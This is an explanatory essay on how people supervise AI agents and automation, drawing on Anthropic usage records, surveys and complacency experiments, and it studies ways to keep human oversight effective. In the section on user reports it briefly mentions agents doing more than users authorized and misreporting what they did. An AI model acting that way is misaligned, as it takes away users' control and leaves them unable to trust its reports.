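A company that runs an AI agent can record every action its users approve and every time they stop the agent. Such records cover millions of sessions of ordinary work, while the experiments with AI assistants involved a few dozen to a few hundred people each. The records show how much people handed over and how often they stepped in, but nobody planted errors in this work and counted who found them. Researchers have had to use interviews and surveys to learn what users noticed and thought.

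### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. By default, it asks for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users can also turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users give agents full automatic approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

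These figures could mean that people supervise less as they get used to the agent. Someone who approves everything in advance has given up the chance to refuse a bad command. Anthropic thinks that experienced users instead change how they supervise. A newcomer who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

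The rise in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's view, since people who had stopped watching the agent could not interrupt it for making a mistake. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and turns may get longer when users stop approving each step. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as much work as a newcomer's, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in slightly less often than a newcomer for the same amount of work.

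Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. Suppose experienced users approve automatically in 40% of sessions and never interrupt in those sessions, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is still 9%.

Users sometimes interrupt an AI agent for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

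The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who kept having trouble with the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching that number. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users have generally stopped watching, but they don't show whether these users supervise as well as they did at the start.

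Users who step in while an agent is working can correct a mistake only if they can see it and still undo it. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use Claude. About 8,000 of these actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a user would have had to object beforehand.

People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest API tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

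Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Asking helps only with problems that the agent detects.

### How often people hand over a whole task

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, sorts conversations by how much the user takes part. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little further input. Anthropic counts these conversations as automation, along with those in which the user only sends short corrections. It counts conversations as "augmentation" when the user works on something with Claude, asks it for feedback or learns from it.

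Anthropic found that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total between January and August 2025. These figures are for Claude.ai, the chat product, although *Babysitting AI Agents* attributes the rise to Claude Code. The Decoder reported that by November the share had fallen to 32% and augmentation had overtaken automation, 52% to 45%. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported a further slight rise in augmentation.

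People in general may not have become less willing to delegate. Coding work was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code and the API over the same period, so some of the heaviest delegators may have left the chat product. Anthropic also found that automation patterns made up 77% of business use through the API in 2025. But software sends these requests, and a person may check the results where Anthropic cannot see.

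In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) compared its products on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, an agent product for work beyond coding. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single prompt in the median Claude Code session.

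The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people who like to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code. An employer comparing two workers who use different products could easily mistake this difference for a difference in diligence. The writer who sent one prompt may also have spent an hour editing the article in another program.

On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to have directive conversations, in which they hand over a whole task, according to the newsletter The Business Engineer. Anthropic found that their conversations also succeeded more often, by three to five percentage points depending on which other differences it controlled for. However, Claude judged whether conversations succeeded, and people who found it disappointing would have been less likely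 to stay for six months.

This seems to contradict the records from Claude Code, where experienced users approved more actions automatically. But users delegate a whole task in a directive conversation, whereas automatic approval only lets the agent carry out the steps within a task without asking. A programmer can approve every step in advance and still discuss the design with the agent at length. On Claude.ai, at least, experience does not seem to move people from cooperation to delegation, although the familiar account of complacency predicts that it would.

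### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a classifier to identify the meaningful decisions in each session and who made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

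Most of these people were therefore delegating within largely their own plan, much like an air traffic controller who decides that one aircraft should pass behind another and leaves the turn to the machine. But the average includes sessions in which Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Each prompt in those sessions set off about 16 actions, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution.

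People who knew more about the subject handed over more work at a time. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely to end in what Anthropic calls verified success. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those by experts still reached verified success, compared with 4% of those by novices.

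The people who set off the longest chains of actions had better results, so heavy delegation is not a reliable sign of poor supervision. An expert can give a precise instruction that keeps an agent doing useful work for longer, and knows what to ask it to verify.

Circularity is a risk because Anthropic's classifier rated expertise from the same conversations, partly by whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A smooth session could have made the user look more knowledgeable than she was.

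Verified success also does not prove that the work was right. A session qualifies if the classifier labels it successful and there is at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the task or the user's explicit approval. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed silent defects in code that passed its tests, so many of these cases could have counted as verified successes.

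### What an approval reveals

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they receive from Claude Code. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are rubber-stamping requests, because the right rate depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which would do harm. A user who approves 930 may have refused all ten harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones that she preferred to handle differently, or she may have approved all ten and refused 70 harmless ones.

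A log also records that someone approved a command, but not whether they thought about it. A programmer who approves a command in half a second may have recognised it instantly or not read it at all. If she takes a long time, she may have been studying the command or away from her screen. Researchers would need other evidence to tell whether she considered the approval, such as whether she can say afterwards what she allowed. They would also have to examine what the command did to judge whether she was right to approve it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see whether people later used or discarded the code.

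Records from Anthropic's staff suggest that approvals might become careless because agents produce so much to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools that showed what their agents were doing, and monitoring several agents at once.

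Agents waiting for human input account for 80% of delays in Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Every minute that an employee spends considering one request therefore holds up work elsewhere. Because of this delay, a sensible person should check less than she would with a single agent, but a hurried person also has a reason to approve without reading. The records would look much the same whether people were checking less for good reason or approving without reading.

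Some of Anthropic's older figures seem more reassuring, though they also rely on Claude's judgment of whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, its staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the success was real, staff had good reason to step in less. But any failure that neither Claude nor the staff noticed would have made the trend look better.

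### What users notice

Users can describe failures that logs do not identify, but only those they have discovered. *Babysitting AI Agents* analyses 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, excluding tasks that were too hard for the agent. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, including doing more than the user had authorized, misreporting what the agent had done, and using up time and money without making progress.

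The researchers used a language model to classify the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one such failure. That is fewer than 3% of the posts, but this share is a poor measure of how often agents fail, because people choose what to post and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. The researchers used the posts to identify kinds of failure, and asked 73 experienced users how common the failures were.

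These users remembered few kinds of failure unprompted, so the researchers showed them concrete examples. The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If they were right, people who check only when something looks wrong will tend to miss the most severe failures.

Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did participants who only thought it could happen. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But part of the difference would appear even if it hadn't, because people who don't notice a failure would report never having experienced it. For the same reason, the hardest failures to notice may be more common than any survey of users can show.

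One Reddit user had the opposite problem from complacency, watching most of the agent's actions and finding that the work took several times longer than doing it by hand. Such a person may do better to delegate less, since checking an agent that often strays can take more time than the agent saves.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their thinking when they used AI at work, and collected 936 examples of that use. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability. They also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

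This pattern is consistent with both over-reliance and sensible delegation. A worker who trusts the AI to format a table and saves her attention for the argument will report less critical thinking about the table. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's work was right, so the survey cannot show how often people's confidence in it was misplaced. People may also find it hard to judge their own thinking and, like the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, realise only later that they had stopped checking.

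### Handing over and joining in again

Most AI agents work while the user waits, then present a finished result. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied what happens when people can see the work and join in. They built an agent for Figma, a program that designers use to lay out websites and apps. The agent placed each button and frame on the page one at a time, and a small character showed where it was working.

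Ten professional designers used the agent for two tasks lasting 15 and 25 minutes. All said they felt they were working with it instead of delegating to it and reviewing the result. Several realized partway through that the agent had misunderstood them or that their own instructions had been unclear. One noticed the direction it was taking with the top of a page and began looking for reference images for the next section.

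That designer's search depended on what the agent was doing, so it was part of the same plan, although looking away from the agent might have seemed like neglect on video.

Cooperation broke down when the designers edited the page themselves. The agent could not distinguish their changes from its own, and sometimes misread or reversed them. This discouraged the designers from intervening again, so their low rate of intervention was not due to trust or laziness. In Hoc's terms, only the designers could detect interference, so they had to avoid creating it.

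Son and colleagues then built a second agent, which tracked the user's edits and decided whether to change its plan in response. Twelve designers used it over two days. They worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of turns (86 of 255). Some finished a task that the agent had not yet reached, and others copied its unfinished work and developed the copy independently. Seeing half-finished designs also made them aware of preferences they had not thought to mention.

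These designers watched, joined in and handed work back within a single task, rather than moving steadily from cooperation to delegation. However, the study lasted only two days, which is too short to show whether they would keep doing this after months of good results. The designers may also have taken part more because design is partly a matter of taste and they cared how the page looked. An accountant who hands over a reconciliation may not want to join in halfway through.

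### Measuring a tendency to complacency

Employers might prefer to identify people prone to complacency before making them supervisors. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire in the early 1990s to measure this tendency, but most of its questions were about how much people trusted particular machines. The researchers grouped the answers of 139 people under four factors: confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

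Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, tested the 12 items they could obtain from the old scale on 475 people recruited online. The answers fitted neither the original four factors nor a single factor, and some items concerned technology that few people still used, such as video recorders. The researchers therefore wrote ten new items that named no particular machine and mostly described somebody with a lot to do.

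The new items formed two scales. "Alleviating workload" measures how much people favour using automation when they are busy, with items such as whether it makes sense to delegate a task to it. "Monitoring" measures how strongly people believe that automation doesn't need watching, with items such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. Merritt and colleagues found these two groups of items in one half of their sample and confirmed them in the other.

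The same people also said how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they were very busy. Their answers were used to test whether the scales predicted complacency. A negative correlation in the table means people who scored higher on a scale said they would monitor less.

| Scale | What a high score means | Correlation with stated monitoring |
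|---|---|---|
| Original complacency scale | Confidence in various machines | −0.08 |
| Alleviating workload | Favours delegating when busy | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | Sees little need to watch automation | −0.38 |
| Propensity to trust machines | Generally trusts machines | −0.15 |

Only the monitoring scale was much related to what people said they would do, and even that explained about 14% of the variation in their answers. The wording of the items and the paper's discussion suggest that high scorers on this scale are more complacent, although one passage in the paper describes them as less so.

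The weak correlation for alleviating workload is the most interesting result for judging whether delegation is a warning sign. People who were keen to hand work to a machine said they would monitor it about as often as anyone else. Scores on the two new scales were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. Merritt and colleagues concluded that deciding to use automation is separate from deciding to check on it.

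But this evidence is all answers to questions. Nobody in the study supervised a machine, and most participants had used only everyday automation such as car navigation. The successful scale measures whether people think monitoring is worthwhile, and the test measures whether they say they would monitor, so some agreement is unsurprising. Merritt and colleagues recommended checking the scale against eye movements or the time people take to notice a failure. Without such a check, their paper gives employers no basis for using the scale to select pilots or control room operators.

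A high score on the monitoring scale may also reflect a reasonable opinion. One item is about whether watching automation carefully takes time away from more important or interesting things, which it often does. Because the questionnaire does not specify a machine, failure rate or stakes, it cannot show whether someone with a high score would monitor too little.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

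Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the job of supervising an agent creates complacency, whereas a questionnaire treats it as something people bring to the job. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, a user has to follow the agent's plan, understand its tools and judge each request as an expert would. But the agent produces more material than she can review, and asks for approval so often that she stops reading the requests. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems.

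This combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that agents overload their supervisors now, a problem that would ease as soon as supervisors had fewer agents or better tools. The other is that using agents gradually destroys the abilities needed to supervise them, so even a supervisor with plenty of time would miss errors she once would have caught.

The usage records support the first claim fairly well. People who would need half a week to read their agents' work cannot check all of it and also do their own jobs. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who take these shortcuts save time but miss silent failures.

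The second claim is harder to reconcile with the records. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more than newer users do, and long-standing Claude.ai users hand over fewer whole tasks. One might expect the opposite if supervision wore people down. However, neither comparison measures how the same people's ability to find errors changes over time, and in both cases those who fared badly may have stopped using the product.

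Anthropic's June 2026 study also linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude. Of these people, 68% said that they learned more with AI. Heavy delegators were about as likely as everyone else to say this, and more likely to say that AI had increased the value of their skills. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and do not rule out an erosion of skills. People who are losing the ability to spot errors will notice fewer of them, and may take this as a sign that nothing is wrong.

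Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between brain regions. This could reflect less effort on the essay rather than a lasting loss of ability. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to take the model away and find that its users then wrote or judged essays worse than people who had never used it.

Their argument seems strongest for people who are still learning. Many of today's experienced users learned their trade before agents existed, which may help them supervise, as manual practice helped people in Kessel and Wickens's experiment. A newcomer may never acquire the knowledge that made expert sessions succeed. In the Claude Code records, 19% of novices gave up without writing any code when a session ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. The records do not show whether using the agent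 keeps people novices. Anthropic could investigate this by following new users for a year and testing them on work that contains known errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train AI models on people's responses to the models' work. If developers treat approval as a sign that the work was good, careless approvals could teach a model to repeat its mistakes, and later users would have to supervise the resulting agent.

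## Trials of ways to keep users checking

Trials of countermeasures can help explain why people who delegate check little, which records of their behavior cannot show. Researchers change one thing and see whether monitoring recovers. If people become complacent because they have withdrawn from a task, giving them a part in it again should help them notice failures. If a measure also works while leaving them just as withdrawn, withdrawal cannot be the whole cause.

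Researchers have tried temporarily handing the task back to users, letting trainees see the machine fail, and making people decide before they see the machine's answer. Carmakers have added devices that monitor the driver.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the simulated cockpit from the 1993 experiment, again with automated engine gauges. Everyone worked for three half-hour sessions. Midway through the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. Afterwards, both groups caught significantly more automation failures than people who never took over the gauges.

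*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, gives figures from what seems to be an early version of this study, with 18 non-pilots. All the groups caught about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, the two groups that could take over the gauges averaged about 62%. Members of the second group took over only if they had caught fewer than 57% of failures, but since the average was 35%, most of them probably took over, and so the two groups were treated nearly the same.

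This would be expected if withdrawal causes complacency. But people in the 1993 experiment also caught far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, even though they never got the gauges back. The period of manual control may therefore work partly by breaking the routine. It also gave people ten minutes of practice at spotting the same malfunctions they later had to catch. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that had an equally long interruption while the gauges stayed automated.

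Giving people the whole job without announcing the change may not fully restore their checking. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, shut off the gauge automation for the last 20 minutes of an experiment to simulate a total failure. People used to constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people used to varying reliability.

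The benefit of the manual spell faded over the following blocks. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people took over the gauges from the automation twice in two hours, for a sixth of the time in total, and their detection of failures stayed better overall than before the first spell. Experienced pilots also benefited from a single spell. But the failures were all of the same kind, so these experiments do not show whether the extra vigilance would extend to other faults, such as one in the fuel system.

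A later study found no significant benefit from returning the gauges to manual control. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, assigned 60 people to different versions of the cockpit simulation and different screens. Four groups took manual control of the gauges for a period halfway through, while a fifth never did. Only the version of the simulation had a significant effect. Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this study and the 1996 one, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation for the lack of benefit. The study could have missed a modest benefit because it had only one comparison group, but it makes the jump from 35% to 62% look less dependable.

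Switching too often can also harm performance. In another of the Navy experiments, either the participant or a computer switched the automatic flying on for two minutes at a time. Participants did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The drop in performance seemed smaller when people controlled the switching themselves. In the French air traffic study, by contrast, controllers did better when the computer allocated the conflicts. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues used ten-minute spells and found no lasting harm from returning to manual control.

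Having the user and the machine take turns monitoring the gauges does more than the other countermeasures to restore the user's part in the work. It is still not quite cooperation, because only one of them monitors at a time.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

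The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The table shows how many students in each group failed to catch each error.

| Error by the aid | Students who had only had a warning | Students who had seen missed alarms in training |
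|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Seeing the aid fail during training was much more effective than a warning and took no extra training time. Students who had seen it fail opened about a third more readings per minute while no alarm was showing. The other students seem to have learned the same lesson from the first missed alarm on the job, which is an acceptable way to learn only if the first failure does little harm.

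During the first nine faults, only one group had seen the aid fail, but that group checked the diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other. By the time a wrong diagnosis appeared, the alarm had failed for both groups, so the last row is a poor comparison between them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier found the reverse pattern in trainees who had met wrong diagnoses. These trainees checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported nothing wrong.

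Bahner and colleagues reasoned that trainees need to see each main function fail. That is feasible for an aid that raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis, but harder for an AI agent, whose failures the Reddit study sorted into 23 categories.

The effect can last for at least two hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar aid, which misdiagnosed the first fault for half of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Some students worked for four half-hour blocks before this test. Those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, and the rest opened 92.0%. The difference held throughout, even as trust in the aid partly recovered, and the fuller checks did not take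 significantly longer.

This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment with programmers, who became vigilant after a visible failure but seemed to stop once the agent had succeeded again. The students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and knew which readings would show that a diagnosis was wrong. A bad experience may affect people for longer if they know what to check.

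However, students who opened the right readings did not always use them. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. The same was true of 11 out of 18 in an earlier experiment described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

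Failure training does not change how much of the work the user does, so its success suggests that withdrawal is not the only cause of complacency. People may also check too little because they have never seen the machine be wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. In the trials, some people did still follow wrong advice after training, but the results also show that the right training can make this much less common.

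### Which part of the work to give back

The earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues also tested whether people supervise better if they do more of the work themselves. One aid only diagnosed faults. A second also listed the steps for dealing with them, and a third carried out those steps once the student approved. Up to half of the students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, whichever aid they had.

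Students who still managed the faults by hand were therefore no better protected against a bad diagnosis. But they kept improving at stabilising the system manually, while students with the most automated aid did not. These students were also more likely to skip the control actions needed to verify the most complex diagnoses.

Keeping one part of a job seems to preserve people's skills for that part without making them more alert to errors in other parts. In the cockpit trials, people took back the same function whose failures they later had to notice. A programmer who edits the layout of an agent's code but not its calculations still contributes, but may be no more likely to catch a wrong total.

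### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The idea came from safety measures in medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to pause or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Similarly, an AI interface can withhold its recommendation until the user has committed to an answer of her own.

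When users commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, they contribute to the judgement again and can compare the two results, which comes close to mutual control in Hoc's sense. A compulsory delay or a checkbox for confirming that they have checked does not restore that contribution, and may leave them with nothing to compare with the machine's answer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative AI conversations, reports that forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But it also cites a trial with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", or liking for effortful thought. Such people are also more likely to over-rely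 on AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), so forcing may be least effective among the users most prone to over-reliance.

Deciding first helps only if users know enough for their own answers to be informative. Even then, they may give up those answers too easily. The quiz teams settled on their own answers first, but nearly always adopted an AI's answer when they were unsure or had none.

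Forcing users to check can also be unpleasant for them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking users to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. The most effective measures were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can add mental load and worsen performance. By contrast, Malaguti's master's thesis, *Interaction Friction in AI* (2024), found that controlled friction improved people's opinions of a chatbot. Users may tolerate a well-chosen interruption, but their opinions are weak evidence that they would catch more errors.

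It is also unclear whether people keep thinking for themselves once the prompts stop. A trial that requires a judgement on every question measures behaviour only while that requirement applies. To test for a lasting effect, researchers would have to remove the requirement and plant more errors, including some of a new kind.

When an agent takes many steps, a user cannot easily commit to the whole answer in advance, but she can help plan the work. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better able to verify and steer a data analysis when the AI divided it into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. A user contributes when she corrects an assumption, such as that refunds don't count. If she clicks "approve" beside each subgoal, she is just answering more permission requests.

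### Monitoring the driver

A driver cannot write down how she would steer before the car steers, so some carmakers monitor drivers' attention instead. Tesla, for example, uses steering-wheel reminders and lockouts.

The evidence that reminders keep drivers attentive is weaker than the evidence for failure training. In the month-long study of new Tesla drivers, people answered the reminders faster but also looked away more. The reminders may still have helped, since without them the same drivers might have looked away even longer. A proper trial would compare drivers who had different reminders, or none, on a test track where researchers could safely stage a failure.

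The Volvo track experiment was a partial test, in which drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the others. A reminder to watch the road could in principle help with any kind of failure, because it does not depend on what the car gets wrong. But a wheel sensor detects force, which a driver can apply while expecting the car to brake.

Nordhoff's keyword search of the Tesla interviews found 19 mentions of the automation switching off because the driver was not monitoring it, and six of it switching off although the driver was supervising. Another ten were about drivers accidentally switching it off by putting the wrong amount of force on the wheel. These counts don't show how often each event happens on the road. But shutdowns while the driver is supervising give even careful drivers a reason to resent the monitoring device, which some drivers defeat by putting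 weights on the steering wheel.

Drivers who get reminders only have to supervise Autopilot more, whereas a driver who is locked out of it has to steer again. The lockout resembles the cockpit trial in which participants who missed too many failures had to take back the gauge task. Those participants were awake and had an easy task to resume, but a drowsy driver may have to take over steering when she is least fit to drive.

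### When extra checks waste attention

All these measures take effort, and if a system is dependable and its errors are easy to fix, a compulsory check may divert attention from work that needs it more. A user who learns that the checks never find anything may also start clicking through them.

Research on over-reliance can overlook the drawbacks of friction. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can also rely on AI too little, and that appropriate reliance means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad. An interface that made users reject everything would eliminate over-reliance but make the AI useless. A fair trial of friction therefore has to count the correct answers users rejected and the time they spent, as well as the errors they caught.

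The usual reply is to require effort only where errors are serious or hard to notice. The earlier sales report example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent produces 100 reports and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Each check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. An error wastes 300 minutes if it is in one of the 90 internal reports and 3,000 minutes if it is in one of the ten that go to investors.

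| Rule | Time spent checking | Expected time saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 reports | 200 minutes | 228 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Check only the ten for investors | 20 minutes | 120 minutes | 100 minutes |

If checking everything makes the user so inattentive that she catches only 40% of errors, the first rule saves 114 minutes but uses 200. Some students opened the right readings without using them, which suggests the danger is realistic.

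Designers can also make checks easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. For the sales report, a link from each total to the transactions behind it might help more than a second approval button.

Silent failures make it harder for a designer to decide when to ask the user for a check, because the agent may report high confidence when it is wrong. The stakes are a better guide than the agent's confidence, since the user can usually tell that a report is going to investors even if she can't tell that it contains an error. Random checks of a few low-stakes reports would still help reveal any rise in the error rate.
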